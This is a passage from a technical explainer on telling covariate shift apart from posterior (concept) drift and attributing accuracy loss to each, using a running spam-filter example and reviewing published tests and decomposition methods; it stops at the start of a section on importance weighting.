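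This makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 labelled messages from each source and ideal classifiers, its standard error is about 0.0023 nats, so the true value of 0.0054 is a little more than two standard errors from zero. In the same data, b's two spam rates would differ by 4.7 standard errors if compared directly. Comparing label rates works much better when a few groups of inputs are known to matter, and the two classifiers are for cases where nobody knows which inputs to compare.

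The posterior information is an average over messages, so labelling more messages of one kind gives that kind too much weight in the average. This does not by itself create a false posterior change, but an operator who sampled by score band should weight the examples to restore the true mix. Estimating the input information requires no labels, so the operator can use the much larger unlabelled sample.

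#### Tests on constructed shifts

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets. Some pairs were synthetic, and others were made from two public datasets, one on electricity prices and one on forest cover. In some pairs, only the inputs differed. In others, Oda had changed the labels within one region of the inputs. The remaining pairs had both changes or neither. The main score was the AUC, which here is the chance that a measure gives a higher value to a random pair with posterior drift than to a random pair with covariate shift.

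The two-classifier estimate had an AUC of 1.0. One other measure, which estimates the same conditional information from each example's nearest neighbours, also scored 1.0. The remaining measures scored at most 0.90. Two measures of distance between inputs, including MMD, scored 0.0 because they respond only to changes in the inputs and so ranked every covariate shift above every posterior drift. Most of the others scored about 0.8.

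Several of those compare posteriors by training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. Each model then has to make predictions for inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, and its mistakes there look like a change in the posterior. In a two-dimensional example with a fixed posterior, one such score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two input distributions moved apart, while Oda's estimate stayed between −0.002 and 0.002.

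An AUC of 1.0 is less impressive than it sounds because the posterior changes were artificial and often large. When the input fully determines the label and P(X) doesn't change, the posterior information divided by ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose label has changed. Changing the labels of 10% of inputs in such data gives posterior information of 0.069 nats, about 13 times the value in the running example.

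#### The effect of dimension

To test the nearest-neighbour measure on high-dimensional data, Oda took a problem with two informative features, changed the labels of 30% of inputs, and added irrelevant features. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. The measure was perfect with up to 32 features in total, but its AUC fell to 0.72 with 64, and it did no better than chance with 256 or more. In high dimensions, an example's nearest neighbours are hardly closer than other examples. Increasing the datasets to as many as 12,000 examples did not make the measure reliable beyond 64 features.

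Two random forests kept an AUC of 1.0 up to 128 features but lost the signal at 256. Gradient boosting, which also combines many decision trees, recovered it at 256 and, with 12,000 examples per dataset, was perfect even at 512. The estimates shrank towards zero as features were added, so a small estimate with many features may mean only that the classifiers could not find the change. Oda found that early stopping, which a popular software library turns on by default for gradient boosting above 10,000 examples, was enough to destroy the signal from the labels.

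### Errors from imperfect classifiers

Real domain classifiers have higher losses than ideal ones. If ε₁ is the excess loss of the input-only classifier and ε₂ that of the joint classifier, the measured difference in large samples is the true posterior information plus ε₁ minus ε₂. Neither excess can be negative, so

true value − ε₂ ≤ measured value ≤ true value + ε₁

The estimate can therefore be too high only if the input-only classifier is poor, and too low only if the joint classifier is poor. Suppose the filter's input-only classifier ignored links and always output 50%, while the joint classifier was ideal. The measured posterior information would be 0.693 − 0.654 = 0.039 nats, over seven times the true value, because everything the link reveals would be attributed to the label.

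Oda built a less obvious case, in which the inputs became more spread out but the posterior stayed the same. A linear input-only classifier could not use the change in spread, but the label depended on how far an input lay from the centre, so the joint classifier could use it indirectly. The result was a false posterior information of 0.024 nats. Gradient boosting removed the error, giving −0.003. (Small negative estimates are normal, and rounding them up to zero would bias an average of several estimates.)

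In Oda's other tests the errors were in the safer direction, towards zero, but nothing guarantees this. The bounds are also hard to compute, because nobody knows the loss of the ideal classifier. One practical check is to train several input-only classifiers and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. Another is to calibrate against data with no posterior drift. To create this data, the operator fits one label model to both datasets together and draws new labels from it for all the inputs. The operator then runs the procedure again, and the posterior information it measures on this data is an estimate of the method's error.

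#### Annotators below the detection floor

Oda also applied the method to CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the same small photographs. In a control test with 10% of the labels replaced at random, the estimate was 3.3 standard errors from the value expected if nothing had changed. Differences between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones or more and less accurate ones, were less than 0.001 nats, too small for the method to detect.

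Oda rightly treats this as a limit on sensitivity, not as evidence that the groups label alike. Labeling can change substantially while the posterior information stays below 0.001 nats. If the inputs stayed the same and the spam rate for every kind of message rose from 48% to 52%, four more messages in every hundred would be spam, but the posterior information would be only 0.0008 nats. Auditing the overall spam share would detect that change with far fewer labels than searching across all inputs.

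The two groups being compared must have labelled different photographs. If both groups labelled the same photograph, a flexible classifier can memorise one copy and use it to identify which group labelled the other.

### Testing whether the posterior changed at all

Statisticians treat the same problem as conditional two-sample testing. The null hypothesis is that P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets, even if P(X) differs, and the test produces a p-value rather than an estimate of how much P(Y|X) changed. An ordinary two-sample test on inputs and labels together is unsuitable because it would also reject when only P(X) had changed.

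Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that with continuous data no test can work without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible pair of distributions with equal posteriors, it detects any given change at most 5% of the time. This is because no two examples have exactly the same input, so a single posterior that jumps up and down fast enough could have produced both datasets. Every usable test therefore depends on the assumption, stated or not, that similar inputs have similar posteriors. The filter doesn't have this problem because hundreds of messages share each input.

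#### Tests based on importance weights

One approach is to reweight one dataset so that its inputs match the other's, then compare the two with an ordinary test. In the running example, 450 of every thousand reweighted training messages are spam with links, but only 350 of every thousand deployment messages are. After reweighting, the best possible domain classifier, given inputs and labels, would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the posteriors were equal.

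An earlier test by Hu and Lei, in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020), also needs an estimate of how likely each label is, given the input, in one dataset compared with the other. It ranks the examples by this ratio and uses the importance weights to correct for the difference in inputs. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) reduces the effect of errors in those estimates and notes that the test statistic corresponds to the average total variation distance between the two conditional distributions. The statistic can therefore also measure how much the two distributions differ.

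Permutation can also control false alarms. In *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025), Bordino and Berrett shuffle examples between the datasets using the importance weights, so that only errors in the weights can cause excess false alarms.

Those errors can cause too many false alarms. This happened with several tests when Lee and colleagues used linear logistic regression to estimate the weights on a superconductor dataset with 81 features. A more flexible kernel version of the regression largely fixed the problem but took much longer to run. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) also warns that density ratio estimates can be poor when there are many features.

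#### Tests based on independence

Equal posteriors also mean that the label and the source are independent given the input, which is the condition for zero posterior information, so any test of conditional independence can be adapted to check for them. Lee and colleagues found that the adaptation needs care, because these tests are designed for a random number of examples from each source, while an operator usually fixes that number in advance. In one simulation with equal posteriors, ignoring this difference gave a test called RCIT a false-alarm rate of 50% at a sample size of 2,000. Drawing the group sizes at random and discarding a few examples reduced the rate to about 5%.

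The generalised covariance measure is a simple test of this kind. The operator predicts both the label and the source from the input, multiplies the two prediction errors for each example, and tests whether the average product is zero. The average can be zero even when the posterior has changed, a weakness the label-share test shares. For example, if the spam rate had risen from 20% to 38% for a and fallen from 60% to 50% for b, the products would cancel exactly.

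Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, avoid the cancellation by testing whether a similar product averages zero at every input. They replace the label with the output of flow matching, a generative AI technique that learns to move random noise step by step until it resembles the data. This works better for outcomes made up of several numbers than for yes-or-no labels. The method is more generally useful because the errors of its two fitted models multiply, so neither has to be very accurate.

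#### What a p-value leaves out

In Hu and Lei's paper, a failure to reject means only that methods based on covariate shift "may be plausible". A rejection doesn't show that the change is important, because a very large sample can make even a trivial change statistically significant, as with tests on the inputs alone.

*Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) replaces the null hypothesis that there is no difference with the hypothesis that any difference is no larger than a chosen threshold. Suppose the operator considers a change of up to five points in b's spam rate harmless. With 1,000 labelled messages from each source, the observed fall of 13.3 points exceeds that threshold by about 2.9 standard errors, which is good evidence that the change matters.

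If a test rejects, the operator will want to know where the posterior changed. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) offers both global tests and local tests, which look for a difference near a chosen input. The global tests did well in simulations by Lee and colleagues, but they took more than five minutes on 2,000 examples, while most of the other tests took seconds.

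### When training and deployment inputs barely overlap

No amount of information about T can exceed the initial uncertainty of ln 2. The chain rule therefore implies

posterior information ≤ ln 2 − input information

If the inputs alone nearly identify the source, the labels can add little information about it. In the running example, this limits the posterior information to 0.659 nats, which makes no difference. But suppose the company replaces its mail system, and 95% of deployment messages have a format that only 5% of training messages had. The format alone gives 0.495 nats of information about the source, so the posterior information can be at most 0.199 nats. If every training message in one format was spam and every one in the other was legitimate, and deployment completely reversed this, the posterior information would be 0.199 nats. It would be 0.693 nats if the mix of formats had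 stayed the same.

The measured value shrinks in the same way for smaller changes. If the spam rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for every message, the posterior information would be 0.0090 nats with identical inputs but only about 0.0017 nats with the new mail system, even though the fall is just as large for the people reading the mail. A small posterior information is therefore inconclusive when the input information is large. Oda's companion paper *What Changed?* (2026) adds a third type of drift alarm, "incomparable", to the types for changes in the posterior and changes in the inputs.

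The overall figure can also hide a local problem. Suppose 5% of deployment messages are of the QR-code kind, c, which never appeared in training. These messages add little to the input information, and their labels add nothing to the posterior information. It is worth reporting the share of deployment inputs that the input-only classifier assigns to deployment with near certainty, because comparing posteriors reveals almost nothing about those inputs.

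Hypothesis tests have the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues, like Zhu and Zhao, assume that the two datasets cover the same inputs, but rare inputs can still cause problems. In one simulation with ten features, Lee and colleagues shifted the average outcome by the same amount under two input distributions. One distribution kept the importance weights within fixed limits, and the other allowed very large ones. The table shows how often four tests detected the shift at a sample size of 2,000.

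| Test | Limited weights | Very large weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain classifier on reweighted data | 99% | 9% |
| MMD on reweighted data (full version) | 100% | 9% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 93% | 70% |
| Conditional MMD, without weights | 100% | 49% |

Lee and colleagues say that tests that don't use weights are comparatively insensitive to this problem. That is fair for the generalised covariance measure, but the projected covariance measure, another independence test, fell from almost 100% to 12%. An operator whose datasets overlap poorly should expect any of these tests to miss changes. The operator can restrict the comparison to inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets, but the conclusion then applies only to those inputs.

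### Comparing posteriors at neighbouring inputs

Chen and Xia pair nearby training and deployment inputs by optimal transport, so they can compare posteriors even without overlap. Optimal transport finds the plan that turns one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. Their version adds a small penalty that spreads the movement out slightly and makes the best plan unique. Their measure of covariate shift is the total movement needed to match the training inputs to the deployment inputs, plus the penalty. For the posterior, they measure the distance between the two label distributions for each pair of inputs that the plan connects, then average over the plan.

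For the filter, suppose the distance between a and b is 1 and the penalty is negligible. The plan moves a quarter of the mail from a to b and leaves the rest in place, so the input measure is 0.25. For the messages that move, the difference between the training spam rate for a and the deployment spam rate for b is 26.7 points. The difference is 13.3 points for the half of the mail that stays at b and zero for the quarter that stays at a. The average over all the mail is 0.133.

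Under the original covariate shift, b's spam rate stays at 60%, but the plan still pairs it with a's 20% for the quarter of the mail that moves. The measure therefore gives 0.10 although neither posterior has changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), an earlier version of the work, makes the distinction clearer by separating a "point" shift from a "pair" shift. Only the point shift, which compares posteriors at the same input, matches posterior drift, since the pair shift compares them at connected inputs.

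| | Covariate shift: inputs | Covariate shift: posterior | Running example: inputs | Running example: posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on the spam share | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Optimal transport | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.133 |

The two optimal transport figures are not on a common scale either. Doubling the distance between a and b would double the input measure without changing the posterior measure. Chen and Xia use both in an upper limit on a model's deployment error, multiplying each by a constant that reflects how sharply the model or its loss can change. The second figure includes some of the effect of moving inputs, but this is not a problem for an upper limit.

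Estimating these quantities adds further error, because two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart in high dimensions. The resulting bias shrinks slowly as the samples grow, and with ten features, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this bias by splitting each sample in two and subtracting the distance between its halves.

Chen and Xia's estimate of the posterior measure has a different bias, because it compares individual labels instead of probabilities. Two messages with links can have different labels even if 60% of such messages are spam in both datasets. With two samples of the filter's training mail, where nothing has changed, the estimate would be about 0.40. Chen and Xia prove an upper limit on this bias and note that it is small when the inputs nearly determine the label, which is not the case for the filter.

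Both problems affect how to read Chen and Xia's results on enzymes, where the task was to predict the temperature at which a protein changes state. They treat each enzyme family as a separate dataset and attribute the models' failure on new families to a large change in P(Y|X). But different families may well occupy different regions of the input space, in which case part of the measured change would come from comparing unlike proteins.

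## Attributing a fall in accuracy to each part

How a change affects accuracy depends on what the classifier predicts for the inputs concerned, but measures of distance between distributions do not depend on those predictions. To find how much each part of the change contributed to a fall in accuracy, an operator has to compare error rates instead.

The filter from earlier blocks every message with a link (b) and lets the others (a) through. In training, it misclassifies 20% of a messages and 40% of b messages, or 30% of all mail. In deployment in the running example, b's share of the mail rises from a half to three quarters and its spam rate falls, so the filter misclassifies 53.3% of b messages and 45% of all mail. The operator has to divide this increase of 15 percentage points between the change in the inputs and the change in the posterior.

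### Two orders, two answers

Either mix of inputs can be combined with either posterior, which gives four error rates.

| | Old posterior | New posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old inputs | 30% | 36.7% |
| New inputs | 35% | 45% |

If the operator changes the inputs first, the error rate rises from 30% to 35% and then to 45%, so the inputs account for 5 points and the posterior for 10. If the operator changes the posterior first, the error rate rises from 30% to 36.7% and then to 45%, so the posterior accounts for 6.7 points and the inputs for 8.3.

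The two orders give attributions that differ by 3.3 points, which is the 25-point rise in b's share multiplied by the 13.3-point rise in b's error rate. They differ only when both the inputs and the posterior change. Under the original covariate shift, where only the inputs change, both orders attribute 5 points to the inputs and none to the posterior.

Kitagawa faced the same choice of weights when splitting differences in death rates. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, warn that an attribution that depends on the order is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". But some questions have a definite answer. If b's old spam rate came back, the error rate would fall by 10 points, from 45% to 35%. If the old mix of inputs came back instead, it would fall by 8.3 points, to 36.7%. Those falls add up to 18.3 points, so no division of the 15-point increase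 can include both figures.

The two orders also require different data. If we change the inputs first, we need the old error rate for every kind of message in deployment, but no such rate exists for QR-code messages because the training data had none. If we change the posterior first, we need the new error rate for every kind of message in the training data, including any that have since disappeared.

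### Comparing error rates on shared inputs

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids both requirements by comparing the posteriors only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. The method starts from the conditional risk, the classifier's average loss at a given input. For the filter, this is its error rate for each kind of message. R_P(x) is the conditional risk in training, and R_Q(x) is the conditional risk in deployment.

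They then define a shared distribution of inputs, S, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is high where both densities are high and close to zero where either is. For the filter, the formula gives 0.167 for a and 0.3 for b, so after rescaling the shared distribution is 35.7% a and 64.3% b. The change in average loss is the sum of three terms:

- familiar inputs: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
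- posterior: E_S[R_Q − R_P]
- rare inputs: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

The familiar-input term is large if deployment has more of the inputs that the classifier often got wrong in training. The posterior term compares old and new error rates on the same inputs. The rare-input term is large if the classifier often misclassifies inputs that are common in deployment but were rare or absent in training.

The filter's error rate on the shared inputs is 32.9% with the old posterior and 41.4% with the new one. The terms are therefore 2.9 points for familiar inputs, 8.6 for the posterior and 3.6 for rare inputs.

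To estimate them, the operator needs labelled examples from both datasets and a domain classifier:

1. Compute the classifier's average loss on the training distribution, using held-out data, and on the deployment data.
2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs, and use it to estimate the probability that each example came from deployment. If the datasets differ in size, adjust the probabilities to those for an equal mixture.
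3. Weight each training example by its probability of coming from deployment, and each deployment example by its probability of coming from training.
4. Compute the weighted average loss in each dataset. These are the two averages over S.
5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

For the filter, training messages get weights of 1/3 for a and 0.6 for b, and deployment messages get 2/3 for a and 0.4 for b. Examples whose source is hard to guess count in both datasets, while those that clearly come from their own dataset get almost no weight.

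Cai and colleagues admit that the division between their two input terms is partly arbitrary. One term uses the old posterior and the other uses the new one, so the rare-input term includes some of the interaction. The choice of shared distribution also has a small effect here. With a density proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the posterior term would be 8.9 points instead of 8.6. Cai and colleagues also found that their conclusions changed little with other choices.

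### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2018, predicting whether a person has a job, and on satellite images, predicting how people use a piece of land or a building. The table gives each term's contribution to the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Familiar inputs | Posterior | Rare inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Virginia model used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
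| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The West Virginia model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of its features. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. The posterior term reflected this difference, with a standard error of about one point. A new model, also trained only in West Virginia but with education as a feature, was 70% accurate in Maryland. The method did not identify education as the missing feature, so an analyst would have had to think of it.

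Link destination plays the same role in the spam example. In both training and deployment, the old filter's error rate is 20% for messages without links, 60% for messages with links to well-known sites and 20% for messages with links to unfamiliar ones. The whole 15-point fall in accuracy is then attributed to the change in inputs, although taking the destination into account changes neither the filter nor the mail. A new filter that blocked only messages with links to unfamiliar sites would have a deployment error rate of 32.5%.

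The two age experiments imitate a survey that reaches too many young people, such as one held near a college campus. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy on the general population was 66%, compared with 73% for a model trained on people of all ages. When the data included older people but too few of them, accuracy was 69%, and reweighting the existing data raised it to 80%. The relative size of the familiar-input and rare-input terms is a weak guide to whether reweighting will be enough. Cai and colleagues suggest that a larger familiar-input term is a sign that it may be, but the rare-input term was more than twice as large in the experiment where reweighting raised accuracy to 80%. It is more useful to check whether the training data contain any examples of the underrepresented inputs.

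In the satellite experiment, the training images date from before 2013 and the deployment images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues applied their decomposition to the learned features instead of the raw images. Domain-adversarial training, which forces the features to have matching distributions, cut the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the posterior term rose from zero to 5.3, so the total fall in accuracy stayed at about 7 points. This result fits Federici and colleagues' warning about such methods.

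### Weak overlap and poor domain classifiers

A domain classifier that learns nothing gives every example a probability of one half. All the weights are then equal, the two input terms are zero, and the whole fall in accuracy is attributed to the posterior. For the filter, the posterior term would be 15 points instead of 8.6. Some of the 5.3 points in the satellite result could be input change that the domain classifier missed, because it was a logistic regression and the adversarial features were trained to be hard to tell apart. The published standard error of 0.4 points would not reveal such a mistake, but repeating the analysis with a more flexible classifier might.

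The operator can check the weights by comparing the weighted inputs from the two sources. In the spam example, correct weights make links appear in 64.3% of the weighted mail from each source. Equal weights would leave the figures at 50% and 75%, a clear sign that the domain classifier had failed.

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, offer some protection by combining the weights with a second model that predicts the outcome from the inputs. Applied to the filter's errors, with the inputs changed first, their formula is

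E_Q[g(X)] + E_P[w(X)(loss − g(X))]

where g(x) is the predicted loss at x and w(x) is the importance weight. Like the corrected estimate of the label share, it needs only g or the weights to be right. If g wrongly predicts a 30% error rate for every message but the weights are right, the second average adds the missing 5 points. In simulations, the combined method did as well as whichever of its two models was correct, but it had larger errors when both were wrong. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues recommend fitting the models on different data from those used for the final averages, and calibrating the domain classifier's probabilities.

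Even with perfect weights, weak overlap can make a single term misleading. In the new mail system, 95% of deployment messages have a format that only 5% of training messages had. The shared distribution gives each format half the weight. Suppose the filter's error rate was 10% for both formats, and in deployment it rises to 20% for the old format only. The overall error rate rises by just half a point, to 10.5%. But the posterior term is +5 points and the rare-input term is −4.5, because the old format has ten times as much weight in the shared distribution as in the deployment mail. The terms are correct, but an operator who saw only the posterior term would greatly overestimate the rise in error.

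Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. In this example, 1,000 weighted training messages are about as informative as 190 unweighted ones. With ordinary importance weights, which can be arbitrarily large, they would be about as informative as 55. If the two datasets had no inputs in common, the shared distribution would not exist and the decomposition would be meaningless, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

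### Averaging over the orders

Another way to handle order dependence is to average over all the orders. In game theory, the Shapley value gives each player a share of the team's winnings equal to the average amount that player adds, taken over every order in which the players could join. Budhathoki and colleagues treat the factors of a joint distribution as the players and use the method to explain changes in distributions. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain changes in a model's performance.

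With only two factors there are two orders, and the posterior's share is

Σ ½[p(x) + q(x)] × [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)]

For the filter, this is 8.3 points, and the remaining 6.7 are attributed to the inputs. Kitagawa's averaged weights would give the same result, and so would the posterior term of Cai and colleagues if the shared distribution is an equal mixture of the training and deployment inputs. The shares always add up to the total, and a factor that did not change gets zero. However, they do not measure how much the error rate would fall if one of the changes were reversed.

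The method is more useful with many factors, such as patients' ages, their vital signs given their age, and their survival given both. However, the number of combinations doubles with each factor. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less computation, which changes each factor once, in causal order. If inputs cause labels, the inputs change first, and 10 points of the fall are attributed to the filter's posterior.

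Even with averaging, the attribution depends on the choice of factors. If the operator splits the filter's data into P(Y) and P(X|Y), all 15 points are attributed to P(X|Y) in either order, because the label share has not changed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this dependence with two linear examples, one in which the mean of Y changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, and one in which the mean of X changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. A given model loses the same amount of performance in both, so they conclude that attribution requires knowing the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. This conclusion is a little too strong for their own examples, since labelled data would show which conditional distribution had stayed fixed. Causal knowledge is necessary when both have changed, or when one has stayed fixed by coincidence.

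Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on Midwestern data to predict deaths in intensive care and then used in the South. The model's Brier score, its mean squared error, rose by 0.0366, and the change in patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%. After they added data on older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages need not match, because retraining changes the model as well as the mix of ages. The test was partly artificial, since they had removed older patients from the Midwestern data to create the problem. When the task was to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the fall in accuracy to a change in P(X).

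Estimates from small datasets can vary widely. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients. They measured performance by the overlap between the model's outline and an annotator's. When they tested a model against a different annotator, annotation accounted for a fall of 7.4 points on average and image acquisition for 1.6. When they tested on scans from a different imaging centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. In both cases the factor that was meant to change accounted for more of the fall, as expected, but the standard deviations were mostly larger than the averages (7.4 ± 8.9 for annotation, for example). The method also attributed part of each fall to the factor that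 was not supposed to change. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that this happened because the annotators labelled different cases or changed their habits over time. Errors in the domain classifiers could have the same effect, and the paper notes that the method still needs testing on synthetic data with known answers.

### Changes that an average hides

Suppose half the mail still has links, but the spam rate falls from 20% to 10% for a and from 60% to 50% for b. The filter's error rate falls by ten points for a and rises by ten points for b. The overall error rate is still 30%, and the posterior's share is zero under every method described so far.

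When there are two labels and the filter always blocks or always allows a given kind of message, any change in the posterior at an input changes the error rate there. Accuracy can therefore stay the same under posterior drift only if improvements at some inputs offset declines at others. With other loss functions, the expected loss can stay the same even at a single input where the posterior has changed. In the linear setting of Zhang and colleagues, suppose a model predicts Y = X and the true slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The predictions are now off by the same amount as before, but in the opposite direction, so the squared error is unchanged and none of any change in performance is attributed to the posterior.

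It helps to choose a loss that matches how people use the classifier. If spam rates rise by ten points for both kinds of message, to 30% and 70%, the filter's error rate stays at 30%. But if users rely on its stated probabilities, which are still 20% and 60%, the harm shows up in the Brier score, which rises from 0.20 to 0.22.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, look directly for harm in subgroups. They imagine a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. This small overall difference could conceal a large decline for some patients. They use their method, SHIFT, to look first for where accuracy has fallen and then for variables that could explain the fall.

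The operator begins by choosing a minimum subgroup size and the largest fall in accuracy that is acceptable. For a subgroup A, SHIFT measures the effect of the posterior as

E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X in A]

and the effect of the inputs as the change in the average of R_P within A. This amounts to changing the inputs first. Among b messages in the running example, the posterior effect is 13.3 points and the input effect is zero.

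Searching through many subgroups would normally produce false alarms. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to find a subgroup where accuracy seems to have fallen and the rest to test whether the fall is real. In a simulation where the posterior changed only in the tails of one variable, SHIFT detected the problem 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of distribution change.

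If the test finds a harmed subgroup, the second stage tries simpler explanations. For the posterior, each candidate explanation assumes that the new probability of a label depends only on the old probability and a few chosen variables. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup has a fall in accuracy that the candidate leaves unexplained. If it finds no such subgroup, it flags the variables as a possible explanation. With little data, the test may lack the power to detect one, so a flagged variable should be investigated further before it is treated as a cause.

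*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives each variable a Shapley value instead. The value reflects how much of the variation in performance change across cases the variable can explain. The method provides confidence intervals and does not require a causal graph, but Singh and colleagues say that methods of this kind generally need large datasets.

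Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance and then used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half the Louisiana data. SHIFT flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation for both the input effect and the posterior effect. They then updated the model only for the affected subgroup and only with those variables. The model's AUC for ranking insured people above uninsured ones rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% when they retrained the model for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

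The hospital example is more persuasive. A model for predicting unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. In a subgroup containing 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, it lost 15.4 points. SHIFT's leading explanation for both the input and posterior effects was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers then found that this variable had been extracted differently from the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the extraction, the test for harm from input change was no longer significant.

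### What is left over in credit models

Banks often judge a credit model by its KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. A higher value means better separation. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes four steps for investigating a fall:

1. Use repeated resampling to check that the fall is larger than chance would explain and exceeds the bank's limit, for example 20% of the original value.
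2. Remove the effect of new and discontinued loan products, and reweight the old data to match the current mix of products.
3. Reweight the old data again to match the current inputs, using a domain classifier.
4. If the remaining fall still exceeds the limit, treat it as deterioration of the model.

For the spam filter, links appear in 75% of training spam and a third of legitimate training mail, so the KS statistic is 41.7%. In deployment it falls to 20.8%. Reweighting the training mail to match the deployment inputs gives 30%, so the change in inputs accounts for more than half of the fall. The deployment statistic is still 31% lower than the reweighted one, so the case goes to the last step.

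Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data. In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, which correctly attributed the fall to the inputs. In a second simulation, the inputs stayed the same but the model separated good and bad borrowers less well, and the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, so a change in inputs did not explain the fall. The domain classifier in the second simulation had an AUC of 0.644, although the inputs had identical distributions. Wang calls this close to uninformative, but it suggests that the classifier was fitting noise. With real data, a bank might mistake such an AUC for evidence that the inputs had changed.

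Because the procedure follows a fixed order and stops once the remaining fall in accuracy is within the limit, it can leave a moderate posterior change unexamined if the change in inputs explains most of the fall.

Whether the leftover fall counts as posterior drift depends on how strictly the term is used. Wang calls it consistent with concept drift and lists three possible sources: a changed relation between inputs and defaults, a weaker ordering of borrowers by score, and a model that is too simple for current conditions. If the weights are exact, the overlap is full and the scoring formula is unchanged, only a change in the posterior can produce the leftover fall. A weaker ordering would be a result of that change. A model that was always too simple would make the same mistakes on the reweighted old data, so its simplicity alone cannot explain the leftover fall. In practice the weights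 are estimates, so the leftover fall also includes the effect of their errors.

Even a real change in the posterior does not have to mean that borrowers behave differently, because the posterior depends on which features were recorded. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues found a similar remainder in US pay data from 2015, where women earned $7.91 an hour less than men and most of the gap remained after accounting for education and occupation. They call this part "residual" variation and suggest that it may reflect missing information about work experience, as well as discrimination or differences in wage bargaining. A method that assumes covariate shift, such as the one in *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), cannot attribute any of the fall in accuracy to the posterior.

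Faulty records can also change the posterior. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records, it may record their activity as zero. Many of these users are still active and unlikely to leave, so the chance of leaving given zero recorded activity falls, although nobody's behaviour has changed. In a simulation with this fault in half the records, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and the share of leavers found, with an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed. When users' behaviour did change, the error from weighting was 0.01.

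The spam filter's faulty link detector, which reports links that are not there, could also have caused the 15-point fall in accuracy in the running example. Changing the inputs first attributes 5 points of the fall to the inputs and 10 to the posterior. If the detector were the cause, both parts would come from the same fault, and repairing it would recover all 15 points. An operator could find the fault by opening a few dozen messages marked as having links.

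## Choosing a repair that fits the diagnosis

In the running example, the filter blocks every message with a link (b) and misclassifies 45% of deployment mail. Letting everything through would reduce this to 40%, because only 46.7% of b messages are now spam. No filter that uses only whether a message has a link can do better. We can judge each repair by whether it would lead the operator to stop blocking b, and by what assumptions that requires.

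### Importance weighting

Importance weighting means training a new model on the old labelled messages, with each message counted in proportion to its importance weight w(x). Under covariate shift, any loss satisfies

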